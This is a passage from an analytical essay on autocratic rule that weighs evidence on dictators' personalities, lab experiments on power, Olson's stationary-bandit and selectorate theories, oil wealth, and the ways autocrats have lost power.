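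Hindsight is a more serious problem. One of the two items for psychopathy was whether the candidate "tends to be callous or insensitive", and an expert who has watched a president praise extrajudicial killings will say yes. Nai and Toros stress that they classified the autocrats separately from the experts' ratings, but both drew on the same public behaviour, so the scores may partly reflect the behaviour that got these men classified as autocrats. Experts and students gave similar ratings in a study by Nai and Maier (2019), *Can anyone be objective about Donald Trump?*, but people who follow the same news can make the same mistakes.

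The sample also contains few people who held concentrated rule. All 14 had competed in elections, several were constrained by courts and coalition partners, and the study left out the rulers of China and North Korea. High narcissism wasn't unique to the strongmen, since Emmanuel Macron scored above 3.5. At most, these ratings show that experts also see elected leaders who try to weaken the limits on their power as callous and manipulative, but not whether those leaders were already like that before they took office.

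### Ideology and circumstance

Althaus and Baumann concede that extreme ideologies have plausibly had "a much bigger impact on history" than the personalities of individuals. In a later essay on ideological fanaticism, Althaus and several co-authors argue that fanatics divide the world into good and evil, dehumanise their enemies and accept any means of defeating them. To support the argument, they classified the ten worst atrocities of recent times by whether fanaticism was behind them.

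One objection is that conquest and imbalances of power explain more of the killing than doctrine does. Leopold II's agents in the Congo wanted rubber, and needed no doctrine beyond contempt for the people they forced to collect it. They could use terror because the villagers could not resist rifles. The same is true of much colonial killing, whatever religious or racial theories the conquerors used to justify it.

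It is also hard to decide which cases count as fanatical. In 1965 and 1966, with American encouragement, the Indonesian army and allied militias killed between 500,000 and a million people they accused of communism. Fanatical anti-communism could explain the killings, but the army was also destroying its main rival for control of the country, which fits Van der Maat's account of killing to consolidate power. And if the definition of a fanatic includes a willingness to use any means, it is no surprise to find fanatics behind the worst massacres.

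Ideology and personality are hard to separate, too. Althaus and Baumann cite surveys in which people with stronger dark traits were more willing to support political violence, so a violent movement may attract the people most likely to abuse power. They also point out that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did much less harm. That suggests the ruler matters, but Khrushchev doesn't fit neatly into a theory based on personality. As party boss in Moscow and then Ukraine in the late 1930s, he helped carry out Stalin's purges, but after Stalin's death he released prisoners and denounced the terror. His character had probably changed less than his situation, since Stalin could have had him killed for refusing to take part.

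Fear also affects dictators themselves, because their colleagues are often the people best placed to overthrow them. A ruler who waits for proof of a plot may not survive it. Within days of becoming president of Iraq in 1979, Saddam Hussein announced a conspiracy and had dozens of senior party members arrested. Twenty-two men were soon executed, some by colleagues he had ordered to join the firing squads. The purge may have been partly sadistic, but it also removed possible rivals and made the survivors share the guilt.

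Jun Koga Sudduth, a political scientist, found in 2017 that dictators tend to purge when the risk of a coup is temporarily low, such as soon after taking power in a coup themselves. This timing fits a calculating ruler, and it counts against the claim that rulers become kinder when they feel safe.

James Vreeland's 2008 finding that dictatorships with several parties torture more than those with one or none also points to circumstances. If torture mainly reflected the ruler's own cruelty, we would expect the most closed regimes to use it most. Vreeland argues that where power is partly shared, more people test the limits of what the regime permits, and the regime tortures some of them to enforce those limits, while few people take that risk in a state everyone already fears. A low rate of torture can therefore be a sign of how frightened people are. One-party states can also torture on an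 enormous scale, as Stalin's Soviet Union did.

### Power in the laboratory

The ideal way to test whether power changes people is to assign it at random, which psychologists can do on a small scale. The most famous attempt is the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which Philip Zimbardo assigned student volunteers to play guards or prisoners. Some guards humiliated the prisoners, and he stopped the experiment after six days. But his team had encouraged the guards to be tough. In 2007 Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland showed that the kind of people who volunteered may also have mattered. They placed two newspaper advertisements, one for "a psychological study of prison life" and one for "a psychological study". The people who answered the prison advertisement scored higher on aggression, narcissism and Machiavellianism, and lower on empathy.

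In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Adam Galinsky and colleagues tested whether feeling powerful makes people less likely to consider how others see things. They asked some of 57 students to write about a time when they had power over someone, and the rest about a time when someone had power over them. Each student then drew a capital E on their own forehead. People who consider an onlooker's view will usually draw the E so that others can read it. In the group that recalled having power, 33% drew an E that looked backwards to others, compared with 12% in the other group.

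With so few students, this difference comes down to a handful of people. The experiment also had no neutral group, so it can't show whether power made people less attentive or lack of power made them more attentive. In *Many Labs 3* (2016), researchers at 20 universities tried to repeat ten findings with thousands of participants, including the reported effect of power on perspective-taking, and found no sign of that effect. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues argue in *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019) that asking people in such experiments to remember being powerful may also hint at how the researchers expect them to behave.

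#### Taking money from followers

Samuel Bendahan and colleagues avoided this problem in 2015 by giving people real power over money. They used a version of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum and the others have to accept it. In their theory, a leader who takes an amount *x* gets

benefit = *l* · *x* − λ · max(*x* − *n*, 0)

on top of his basic pay. Here *l* is his gain from each unit he takes, *n* is the most that people around him consider acceptable, and λ is how bad he feels about each unit beyond that. He goes past the norm only if *l* is greater than λ. The theory holds that λ shrinks as power grows, so the same person feels less and less restrained.

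In the first experiment, 162 business students in Switzerland acted as leaders, each with one or three followers in the same room. By default, the leader got 220 points and each follower got 190. The leader could give up 10 points to add 20 to each follower's pay, or gain 50 by taking a total of 60 from the followers. Some leaders had a fourth option, to gain 150 points by taking a total of 180 from the followers. Giurge and colleagues later used the same design with students at another European university and analysed 149 leaders. The table shows how many leaders in each experiment chose an option that gained them points but reduced the group's total.

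| Followers | Options | Bendahan and colleagues (estimated) | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 39% | 24% |
| 3 | 3 | 61% | 26% |
| 1 | 4 | 59% | 53% |
| 3 | 4 | 78% | 47% |

Having more options made leaders more selfish in both experiments, but having more followers did so only in the first. The effect of options is also less certain than the table suggests, because it was no longer significant when Giurge and colleagues added back 14 people they had excluded for playing in very small groups.

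The design also increases temptation along with power, so a leader who takes more when there is more to take has not necessarily changed. A leader with one follower has to take 60 points from that person to gain 50. With three followers he takes only 20 from each, which may feel less harsh. The fourth option brings a much larger reward, and it may make the third look moderate.

Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment followed 168 leaders through 15 rounds. Before anyone knew who would lead, all the participants said which option a responsible leader should choose, and only 3% named the selfish one. Every leader began with one follower and three options. After five rounds, the experimenters gave a randomly chosen group of leaders two more followers, and after ten rounds they gave the same group a fourth option.

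Of the leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option beforehand, 47% of those with little power avoided it throughout the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those who had gained power. In the group that gained power, the estimated chance that a leader would act selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% when leaders got the extra followers, and then to 39% when they got the fourth option. The second rise was clearly significant, but the first fell just short of significance. So both teams' results suggest that leaders respond more reliably to having more options than to having more followers.

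More honest students took less at first, but they also became more selfish as they gained power. Leaders with both high power and high testosterone were the most selfish.

Neither team took power away to see whether its effects lasted. The best evidence that power affects thinking comes from a separate test by Giurge and colleagues. After learning their role but before dividing the money, leaders answered questions about three unrelated moral dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give a suffering patient a fatal overdose. Leaders with three followers relied on general principles about half a standard deviation less than leaders with one. But the evidence that this made them more selfish was weak and depended on the statistical model.

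Power may also change personality. Mead et al. (2018) reported that being put in charge increased narcissistic entitlement among people with high testosterone. If that holds for rulers, some of the narcissism that biographers find in dictators could result from ruling, and estimates based on sitting rulers would overstate how much more likely narcissists are to gain power.

Other experiments suggest that power mostly frees people to act on what they already value. Serena Chen and colleagues reported in 2001 that power made people more selfish if they usually kept track of what others owed them, but more considerate if they usually attended to what others needed. Similarly, Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found in 2012 that power reduced selfishness among people who cared a lot about being moral and increased it among people who cared less. On this view, it matters a great deal who becomes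 absolute ruler.

These experiments differ greatly from governing a country. Bendahan and colleagues' first experiment took about 15 minutes, and leaders went home with between $12 and $21. They had no police force, and they faced neither flattery nor threats to their lives. The experiments could understate the effect of power, because years of flattery could change a person far more than an afternoon in a laboratory. They could also overstate it, because students may feel free to choose a selfish option when a researcher has offered it and the loser misses out on only a few dollars. The experiments do show that many ordinary people will break a rule they have just endorsed when they can profit from it and nobody can object, but not how many of those people would go on to imprison a critic.

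### Growth and years in office

If long rule makes people worse, a dictator's record should worsen over time. *The dictator effect* (2014), by the Utrecht University economic historians Papaioannou and van Zanden, reports that the longer dictators stayed in office, the slower economic growth became, the higher inflation rose and the further institutions decayed. The pattern was strongest in young states and in Africa and the Near East.

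Two things could make a ruler's policies worse over a long reign. One is the dictator's information problem, in which frightened subordinates keep bad news from the ruler. The other is the "winner effect", the proposed tendency of repeated success to change a person's brain and cause overconfidence. The two are hard to tell apart in economic data, because both predict that policy will get worse during a long reign and better under a successor. The winner effect also rests partly on research with animals, which is weak evidence about presidents.

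The decline may also have causes other than the effect of power on the ruler. A dictator's first years may benefit from the recovery after a crisis. Poor countries can grow quickly by copying foreign technology, but this gets harder as they catch up. Old age can damage a ruler's judgement whether or not power has. World prices also matter. Félix Houphouët-Boigny led Côte d'Ivoire from independence in 1960 until his death in 1993. Its economy boomed for two decades on cocoa and coffee, then slumped when prices fell. By then he had ruled for about twenty years, so on a chart of growth against years in office, the slump would look like the effect of a dictator staying too long.

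Another bias works in the opposite direction. Economic failure helps bring rulers down, so rulers who last twenty years are disproportionately those whose economies did well. The damage done by long rule could therefore be larger than measured.

Robert Mugabe's government carried out its worst killing within eight years of his taking office in Zimbabwe in 1980, which makes him a less clear case of a leader corrupted by power than his later record suggests. Between 1983 and 1987, his soldiers killed thousands of civilians in Matabeleland and the Midlands, where his main rival had his support. Estimates often put the number of dead between 10,000 and 20,000. The government had rapidly expanded schools and clinics after he took office, and it was still expanding schools during the killings. His economic record worsened later. Two decades after he took office, his government was seizing farms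 and beating opponents, and by 2008 hyperinflation had made the currency worthless.

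## Why rulers who depend on their subjects treat them better

Even a ruler who cares nothing for his subjects has reason to keep them alive and working if his income comes from them. In the 1950s the political scientist Edward Banfield recorded a southern Italian villager's defence of monarchy on these grounds. The villager said that a king owns the country and so, like the owner of a house, fixes the wiring when it goes wrong. The economist Mancur Olson came across the remark as a student and could not dismiss it. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), he worked out how far it is true.

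### Roving and stationary bandits

Olson found his answer in the story of Feng Yu-hsiang, one of the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s. The warlords taxed people heavily and kept much of the money. But Feng also used his army to suppress bandits, including a large roving force led by a man called White Wolf, and most people in Feng's territory seem to have much preferred him to the bandits.

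A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because the next gang will get whatever he leaves. Villagers who expect this stop producing more than they can hide. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can collect every year, so he gains more by taking only part of the harvest and leaving people a reason to sow again. He also gains by preventing murder, because each death leaves him fewer people to tax. Olson calls this stake in the whole country's output an "encompassing interest".

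McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, turned the argument into a formal model. In a simple version, people work less as the ruler takes a larger share *t* of what they produce:

output = 100(1 − *t*)

ruler's revenue = *t* × 100(1 − *t*)

| Share the ruler takes | Output | Ruler's revenue | Left to subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75 | 18.75 | 56.25 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
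| 75% | 25 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A selfish ruler taxes at 50% and collects 25, the most he can get. His subjects keep the other 25. Bandits who took everything would leave them nothing, but at a tax rate of 25% they would keep more than 50.

The same ruler will pay for some public goods, such as roads and flood defences, because they increase the output he taxes. In the model in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy* (Azfar and McGuire, 2001), he spends until the last unit of spending adds 1/*t* units of output, where *t* is the share of output he takes in tax. If he takes half, that is two units. He would then build a dam that costs 10 and adds 30 to output, because he gets 15 back. A road that costs 10 and adds 15 would also be worth building for the country, but he wouldn't build it because he would get only 7.5 back.

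Olson compares such a ruler to a rancher who waters and protects his cattle, rather than to a wolf, but he doesn't think the ruler is generous. He thinks autocrats' desire for armies, prestige and territory, which has no natural limit, burdens their subjects much more than their palaces do.

Olson assumes that democratic politicians are just as selfish as autocrats, and that a majority will use taxes to take money from everyone else. But the majority also earns wages and profits, so it loses more than an autocrat does when high taxes reduce output. In the example above, a majority that earns a third of all income would do best with a tax rate of 25%, and one that earns half or more would gain nothing by taxing to enrich itself. This advantage disappears if a narrow interest controls policy. Olson estimates that a typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity.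 Such a group gains from a favour unless the favour costs society about a hundred times what the group gets, or more.

Azfar and McGuire show that in this model, an elected local council that served an autocrat's subjects would not levy its own taxes to fill the gaps in his spending. If the ruler already takes half, each extra unit of tax costs people two units, one in the tax and one in lost earnings. If the council spent that unit on something that added two units of output, the ruler would take one of them, so people would gain only one unit for the two they lost.

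### What a short time horizon does

A ruler's restraint depends on how long he expects to stay in power. Suppose his subjects own 100 cattle, which produce 20 calves a year, and he takes 10 of the calves. He collects more this way than by seizing the whole herd today only if he rules for more than ten years. A ruler with a one-in-five chance of losing power each year can expect to last about five years, so he gains more by seizing the herd. He also gains by repudiating his debts and printing money. Olson argues that a ruler with no stake in the future behaves just like a roving bandit.

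An heir can lengthen this horizon, because a king who hopes to pass on the country has a reason not to plunder it in his last years. Olson therefore thinks that subjects had good reason to mean "long live the king" when they said it. But no court could hold the king to a promise not to confiscate property, and people who suspect that he will break his word invest less even if he never does.

Leopold II needed Congolese villagers to gather rubber, but his agents still terrorised them. His short time horizon helps explain this. According to Hochschild, he expected rubber plantations elsewhere to bring down the price within years, so he wanted as much wild rubber as possible before then. In Olson's model, people respond to heavy taxes by working less, which restrains the ruler, but Leopold's agents could force people to work by taking hostages. A ruler's need for labour protects the labourers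 only if they can withhold effort, flee or resist.

Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on an economics blog, questions whether real dictators resemble profit-maximisers, citing Stalin and Mao. Both were as settled as a ruler can be, and both presided over famines that killed millions of the peasants who fed their cities and paid for their factories. Mao may have acted partly on false harvest reports, but he also wanted to transform society, and the stationary-bandit model doesn't account for a ruler who will sacrifice taxpayers to do that. The model better explains why ordinary despots kept order than why a few killed on an enormous scale.

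Public goods can also endanger a ruler. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2006 that rulers may block development if it would help their opponents. They expect moderately secure rulers to block it most, because very secure rulers have little to fear and rulers with strong competitors need results to stay in power. Mobutu reportedly told the president of Rwanda that he should never have built roads, because the rebels were now driving down them to get him.

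### The people who keep a ruler in power

In Olson's account a ruler needs his subjects for their taxes. But no ruler governs alone, and selectorate theory concerns the people he needs more urgently, for their support. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues distinguish the selectorate, everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, from the winning coalition, the smallest group within it whose support keeps him in power. In a democracy the selectorate is the electorate, and the coalition may be close to half of it. In a one-party state the selectorate may include millions of party members, while the coalition is a few hundred generals and officials.

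Suppose a ruler of a million people has $10 million to spend on keeping his supporters loyal. He can build clinics worth $100 to each citizen, or give the money to his supporters.

| Size of the coalition | Cash for each member | Value of the clinics to each member |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100,000 | $100 |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $100 |
| 100,000 | $100 | $100 |
| 500,000 | $20 | $100 |

A ruler who depended on 100 supporters and built clinics would soon lose those supporters to a rival who offered them cash. But clinics are a cheaper way than cash to please 500,000 supporters, so a ruler who depends on that many has a reason to build them whether or not he cares about sick people.

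The size of the selectorate also matters. A member of a coalition of 100 drawn from 100,000 party members would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of keeping his privileges if the next ruler chose a coalition at random. So he stays loyal even if the current ruler pays him poorly, and the ruler can keep more for himself. In a junta where the leader needs the support of 51 of 100 officers, each officer has a better than even chance of a place in the next coalition, so the leader has to treat them well. This would explain why dictators often like large ruling parties whose members are easy to replace.

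The theory fits the weaker growth that some measures show under personalist rulers, but its originators' main statistical evidence has not held up well. Their book *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) reported that countries with larger coalitions had better health, more education and more political rights. But its estimates of coalition size came largely from Polity data, and they had a correlation of about 0.8 with Polity's democracy ratings. Researchers therefore have to compare equally democratic countries to find out whether coalition size itself matters.

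Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that the book had not done this. It controlled only for the part of democracy that coalition size could not predict, so it attributed everything the two had in common to coalition size, just as if it had left democracy out. When Clarke and Stone corrected the error, 28 of the 70 results lost statistical significance and another five became significant in the opposite direction. The book had claimed that people live almost 13.5 years longer under the largest coalitions than under the smallest, more than four times the corrected estimate. It had also reported higher government spending under larger coalitions, but the corrected results showed lower spending.

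Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita, Siverson and Smith accepted the statistical point in a reply, but presented new tests in which coalition size still predicted public goods. In *A new indicator of coalition size*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) later built a measure from V-Dem data and found that it generally did better than eight standard indicators of regime type on 30 measures of policy. This would be more reassuring if critics of the theory had found the same. Any measure built from V-Dem's ratings is also likely to overlap with democracy again.

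Clarke and Stone acknowledge that their correction doesn't refute the theory. If democracy helps people mainly because it makes leaders depend on many supporters, comparing only equally democratic countries removes much of the effect that the theory predicts. A more serious problem is that researchers have no list of the people whose support a dictator needs. In 2015 Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson questioned whether the formal rules of an autocracy determine its selectorate or winning coalition at all.

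### When insiders can remove a failing ruler

Some autocracies have done very well, which would be hard to explain if small coalitions always preferred private payments to public services. Besley and Kudamatsu (2007), in *Making Autocracy Work*, argue that an autocracy's performance depends on what happens to the insiders if they depose the ruler. In their model, a policy such as sound economic management benefits everyone, including the insiders, but a bad ruler can make more for himself by neglecting it. The insiders can remove him, but this may start a struggle for power in which another group could take their place.

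The insiders will remove a failing ruler if

chance of losing power × cost of losing it < chance that the replacement is good × benefit of good policy.

Suppose insiders are deciding whether to remove a bad ruler. Good policy is worth 10 to each of them, and three in ten possible replacements would provide it, so a replacement is worth 3 on average. Each insider would lose 20 by falling from power. If removing the ruler carries a 10% chance of that, the expected loss is 2, which is less than the expected gain, so they remove him. If the chance is 30%, the expected loss is 6, and they keep him no matter how badly he governs. A ruler therefore has more reason to govern well if he knows the insiders would remove him than if they would lose power with him. Fear of falling with him may be why Mobutu's associates put up with decades of ruin.

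The ruler can also try to bribe or repress the insiders. Bribery is cheaper when there are few of them, so Besley and Kudamatsu expect autocracy to work best when the group that can dismiss the ruler is secure and too large to buy off. They rank a successful autocracy below a democracy whose voters reward competence, but above a democracy so divided that each side votes for its own candidate regardless of performance.

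To test the idea, they looked at regimes that lasted at least five years and counted those with a Polity score of zero or below as autocratic. Thirty-five autocracies grew faster than four-fifths of all regimes, democracies included. Of these, 21 also passed every check they could apply, such as allowing for the country's growth under other regimes and for recovery from an earlier slump. The 21 include China after 1976, South Korea in the 1980s, Indonesia from 1967 and Thailand in the 1960s. Successful autocracies replaced their leaders more often than unsuccessful ones. When a leader died of natural causes, insiders in the successful regimes seem to have been able to choose a successor without losing power.

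China fits the theory well. Nobody could remove Mao, who dismissed the defence minister who criticised the Great Leap Forward. After Mao's death, senior figures pushed aside his chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, and later removed two party leaders, Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang, while the party stayed in control. But Zhao fell in 1989 for opposing the use of force against protesters in Beijing, not for governing badly. Insiders hold a ruler to their own interests, so other people benefit only where they want the same things as the insiders.

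Other cases fit less well. Besley and Kudamatsu's list of autocracies that did well on at least two of growth, health and schooling included Spain, Cuba and Chile, where Franco, Castro and Pinochet each held power for well over a decade. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since rapid growth may make insiders secure enough to change leaders. The model also counts an autocracy as successful if the ruler provides what everyone wants, even if he spends all the remaining money on his own group.

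### States that live from oil

If rulers treat their subjects well because they need them, rulers who can live on oil revenue should treat their subjects worse. Producing oil brings in a lot of money but takes few workers, who are often foreigners. Besley and Kudamatsu cite work by Acemoglu, Robinson and Thierry Verdier, who argue that natural resources and foreign aid help bad autocrats survive by letting them buy off the people whose support is pivotal.

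In Olson's model, however, oil alone would not change the ruler's choice. A ruler who gets 1,000 a year from oil can still add 25 by taxing his people at 50%, and he still profits from the dam. The result changes if prosperous subjects are more likely to overthrow him. Suppose letting people prosper raises his chance of losing everything by five percentage points. His expected loss from that added risk is about 1 without oil and about 51 with it, while the gain is 25 in either case, so a ruler with oil would rather keep his people poor.

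The best-known evidence is political scientist Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), which studied 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income, religion and other differences. It also found signs that oil-rich governments used low taxes and generous spending to reduce pressure for democracy, and that they spent more on internal security.

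Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil states may differ from others for reasons that predate oil. The Gulf monarchies, for example, were autocratic before anyone drilled there. Haber and Menaldo used data going back to 1800 to test whether each country became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such tendency over the long run and, if anything, a slight one toward more democracy.

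In 2014 Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalysed these data and argued that treating the whole period together had hidden a change in oil's effect. Until the 1970s foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poor countries. Then governments nationalised the industry, and from about 1980 oil wealth did seem to make a transition to democracy less likely. This fits the dependence argument, since oil can free a ruler from his subjects only once he gets the money. But Andersen and Ross chose the dividing line after seeing the earlier results, and only a few decades of data come after it. Oil probably helps autocracies resist democracy, but the evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies is much weaker.

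Norway is the usual example of a democracy that oil did not corrupt. It had a constitution from 1814 and universal suffrage from 1913, so when companies found the first large field off its coast in 1969, voters could already dismiss a government that stole the oil money. Most of the state's oil income now goes into a public fund. But Norway is one country, and it never came close to relying on oil alone. Taxes on the rest of the economy still pay for most public spending, so the government still needs people who work.

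These studies also measure democracy rather than how well rulers treat people, and oil-funded autocracies treat their people in widely different ways. Equatorial Guinea became one of Africa's richest countries per head after oil production grew rapidly in the 1990s, under a president who had overthrown his uncle, Macías. Yet much of the population remained poor, and child vaccination rates were among the lowest in the world. Citizens of Qatar and Kuwait, by contrast, get free health care and well-paid public jobs and pay no income tax.

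Gulf rulers may be generous partly out of benevolence, but they still need to prevent unrest. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion in new spending on housing, wages and benefits. Foreign workers, who make up most of Qatar's population, have fared much worse than its citizens. The economy depends on their labour, but employers can replace any one of them and the state can deport those who protest. Rulers with oil don't need taxes, but they still need police and soldiers, whom AI might one day replace.

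### What good treatment reveals about motive

Rulers who needed their subjects had selfish reasons to do much of what historians praise them for, such as keeping the peace or digging canals. Their good record is therefore weak evidence of good intentions. Suppose a quarter of rulers are kind, and 95% of kind rulers feed the hungry in a bad year. If selfish rulers need taxpayers, perhaps 80% of them do the same. Seeing a ruler feed the hungry then raises the chance he is kind only from 25% to 28%. If rulers have no use for the hungry, and only 10% of selfish rulers would feed them, the chance rises to 76%.

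Even Joseph II's land reform is uncertain evidence of benevolence, because peasants who kept more of what they grew could also pay more tax and were fitter for military service. He may still have been sincere, since a ruler can want to help people who are also useful to him. But much of the good rule in the historical record would probably have happened without any benevolence. The best evidence of a ruler's motives is how he treated people who could neither enrich nor threaten him, but chroniclers and statisticians have usually recorded the least about these people.

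## How autocratic rule has ended

A ruler who needs soldiers, officials and taxpayers can lose power when they stop cooperating. Most autocrats since 1946 have lost power within a few years, which has limited the harm that the worst of them could do. But a ruler's fall often leaves his regime in place, so leaders and regimes have to be counted separately.

### How long leaders and regimes last

Between 1946 and 2008, the median autocrat held power for three and a half years and the average was 7.2 years, according to *Dictators Who Dominate* (McGovern, 2016), which uses data from the political scientist Milan Svolik. About one in ten lasted 20 years or longer. Many fell within months. Excluding those who lasted less than a year, the median is six years.

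Geddes and colleagues compared their 280 regimes with lists of leaders and found that regimes last about twice as long as individual rulers. The median regime lasted 14 years, but the median for military and personalist regimes was eight. Excluding natural deaths and foreign invasions, about 5% of monarchs lost power in a given year, but only about 2% of monarchies ended. For military rulers the rate was 16% to 20% a year, and for military regimes it was about 13%. In personalist dictatorships the two rates were similar, because these regimes are less likely to outlive their rulers.

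About 45% of leadership changes in autocracies also ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that ended gave way to another autocracy. So the share of leadership changes that led to democracy was at most about

0.45 × 0.5 ≈ 22%.

### Who removed the dictators

Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, examined 316 autocrats who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by what he calls nonconstitutional means. He could establish what happened to 303 of them.

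| How the ruler lost power | Rulers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The 13 unclear cases could only move the insiders' share to somewhere between 65% and 69%. Svolik left out rulers who died naturally and those who left through an election, a vote by a ruling body or a hereditary succession, so this is not a share of all dictators. According to McGovern, about two-thirds of all dictators lost power by nonconstitutional means. Insiders removed about two-thirds of that group, or about 45% of all dictators.

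Some cases could also go in more than one row. In December 1989 a crowd in Bucharest turned on the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, and protests spread across the country. The army then refused to keep shooting, so both the crowd and insiders brought him down. Svolik counts Khrushchev's fall in 1964 as a coup, although the party's Central Committee formally approved it.

### Adding up the dangers

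Demographers and engineers describe risks like these with a hazard rate. For a ruler, it is the chance that his rule, if still standing at the start of a year, ends during that year. Since he can lose power in several ways, his total hazard is roughly the sum of the separate ones:

yearly hazard ≈ insiders + uprising + foreign defeat + death + voluntary exit

Suppose these are 3.5%, 1%, 0.5%, 1.5% and 1.5%, which add up to 8%. The sum is slightly too high because a ruler can't lose power twice in one year, and the exact figure is 7.8%. If the hazard stays at 8% every year, rule lasts on average

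1 ÷ 0.08 = 12.5 years.

Half of such rulers would be gone after about eight years, and 19% would still be in power after twenty.

If the risk of a reign ending were the same every year and the average reign lasted 7.2 years, as in McGovern's figures, the median would be about five years and only 6% of rulers would reach twenty. The actual median is shorter and more rulers reach twenty years, so the risk must be greatest early on. This is probably both because rulers become safer as they learn to control the people around them and because weak rulers fall quickly, leaving the strong ones.

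### Coups and the rulers who outgrow them

Svolik's explanation is that a dictator and his allies can't rely on any court to enforce their bargains, so the allies' only real protection is the threat to depose him. Suppose he takes control of the secret police from one of them. The others may let one small step like this pass, because a failed coup could cost them their lives. But if he gets away with several, they become too weak to remove him. Svolik calls such a ruler an established autocrat, and his examples include Stalin after the purges and Mao in his later years. He expects these rulers to be rare, since most allies act before it is too late.

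McGovern argues that purges work partly by destroying the trust allies need to plot together. A purge may provoke a coup in the short run, but a ruler who survives that danger is much safer afterwards.

The exits of long-serving rulers fit this account. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) studied non-monarch autocrats who were in power at some point between 1992 and 2019. Among those who had ruled for at least twenty years, 31% died in office, revolts removed 24%, and coups removed only 10%. These percentages would fit a group of 29 rulers, in which each ruler would account for more than three percentage points.

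Coups also became rarer against other dictators over the same decades, so length of tenure can't be the whole explanation. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* reports that military coups accounted for almost half of autocrats' exits in the 1960s and 1970s but less than a tenth in the decade to 2012. It attributes the change to the decline of military regimes and to Western governments suspending aid after coups. Coups may not stay rare. Since 2020, soldiers have seized power in Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon, among other countries.

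Coups against autocrats rarely lead to democracy. Between 1950 and 2012, democracy followed 10% of successful coups against autocrats, compared with 20% of all cases in which an autocrat left power. Many plotters want to replace the ruler but keep the system that benefits them.

Democracy is also less likely after a very long reign. *After Putin* found that democracy followed in 24% of cases when a ruler left after twenty years or more, and in 48% when he left sooner. Long-serving rulers tend to weaken the parties, courts and civic groups that a democracy would need. But repression usually eased in the five years after they left, as it did in the Soviet Union after Stalin, so people can be better off under the same regime with a new ruler.

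### Protest and war

Revolts have led to democracy far more often than coups, in 45% of cases between 1950 and 2012. Among dictators who lost power, the share removed by revolts also rose, from 4% during the Cold War to 12% afterwards, partly because coups became rarer. Suppose that 100 dictators lost power, 50 through coups, 4 through revolts and 46 in other ways. If coups then became rare and the 46 other exits stayed the same, revolts would only have to rise from 4 to about 7 to reach 12% of the smaller total.

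In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 large campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to bring down a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns achieved their goals 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that peaceful movements attract more people, including relatives and friends of the soldiers whom the ruler orders to shoot. But people may be more likely to choose peaceful methods against a ruler who already looks weak, which would make those methods seem more effective than they are.

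Peaceful campaigns have since become less successful. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that 65% of them had succeeded in the 1990s but only about 34% since 2010. Violent campaigns since 2010 did even worse, at about 8%. Chenoweth suggests that recent movements have been smaller, have relied too much on street demonstrations, and have faced governments that learned from earlier revolutions.

Whether a protest succeeds depends heavily on what insiders do. In 2005, Uzbekistan's president, Islam Karimov, ordered troops to fire on protesters in Andijan, and they obeyed. He ruled until his death in 2016. In Burkina Faso, senior allies had deserted President Blaise Compaoré and parts of the army had mutinied before crowds forced him out in 2014. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz compared such cases and concluded that rulers who died in office usually had insiders who agreed on using repression.

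Foreign armies removed only 16 of the rulers in Svolik's data, but two of the most murderous regimes of the 1970s fell this way. In 1979 Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia, and Tanzania's army drove out Idi Amin in Uganda. Losing a war doesn't always bring a dictator down. Saddam Hussein survived his defeat in Kuwait in 1991 and fell only when the United States and its allies invaded in 2003. A defeat can also turn insiders against their leader. In Argentina, fellow officers removed General Leopoldo Galtieri within days of the surrender in the Falklands in 1982.

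### Natural death and assassination

A dictator can protect himself from coups and uprisings better than from old age. Even if he has no enemies, his risk of dying rises every year. In rich countries, a man of 65 has a little under a 2% chance of dying within a year, and a man of 80 has about a 6% chance.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz argue in *When Dictators Die* that an autocrat's natural death in office seldom ends the regime. They examined all 79 such deaths between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in place a year later in 87% of cases, compared with 43% after all other kinds of exit, according to ScienceBlog's summary of the study, *When dictators die, stability reigns*. Insiders who benefit from a regime have good reason to agree quickly on a successor. Those in Uzbekistan did so after Karimov's death, although the constitution assigned the interim presidency to someone else.

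The contrast arises partly because rulers who die in office have avoided being overthrown until then, so their regimes were probably stronger than average. Coups and rebellions also often aim to bring down the regime itself. Some regimes do fall after a ruler dies in office. Sékou Touré ruled Guinea for 26 years and died during heart surgery in 1984. Within days, before his party had settled the succession, soldiers seized power and dissolved the party.

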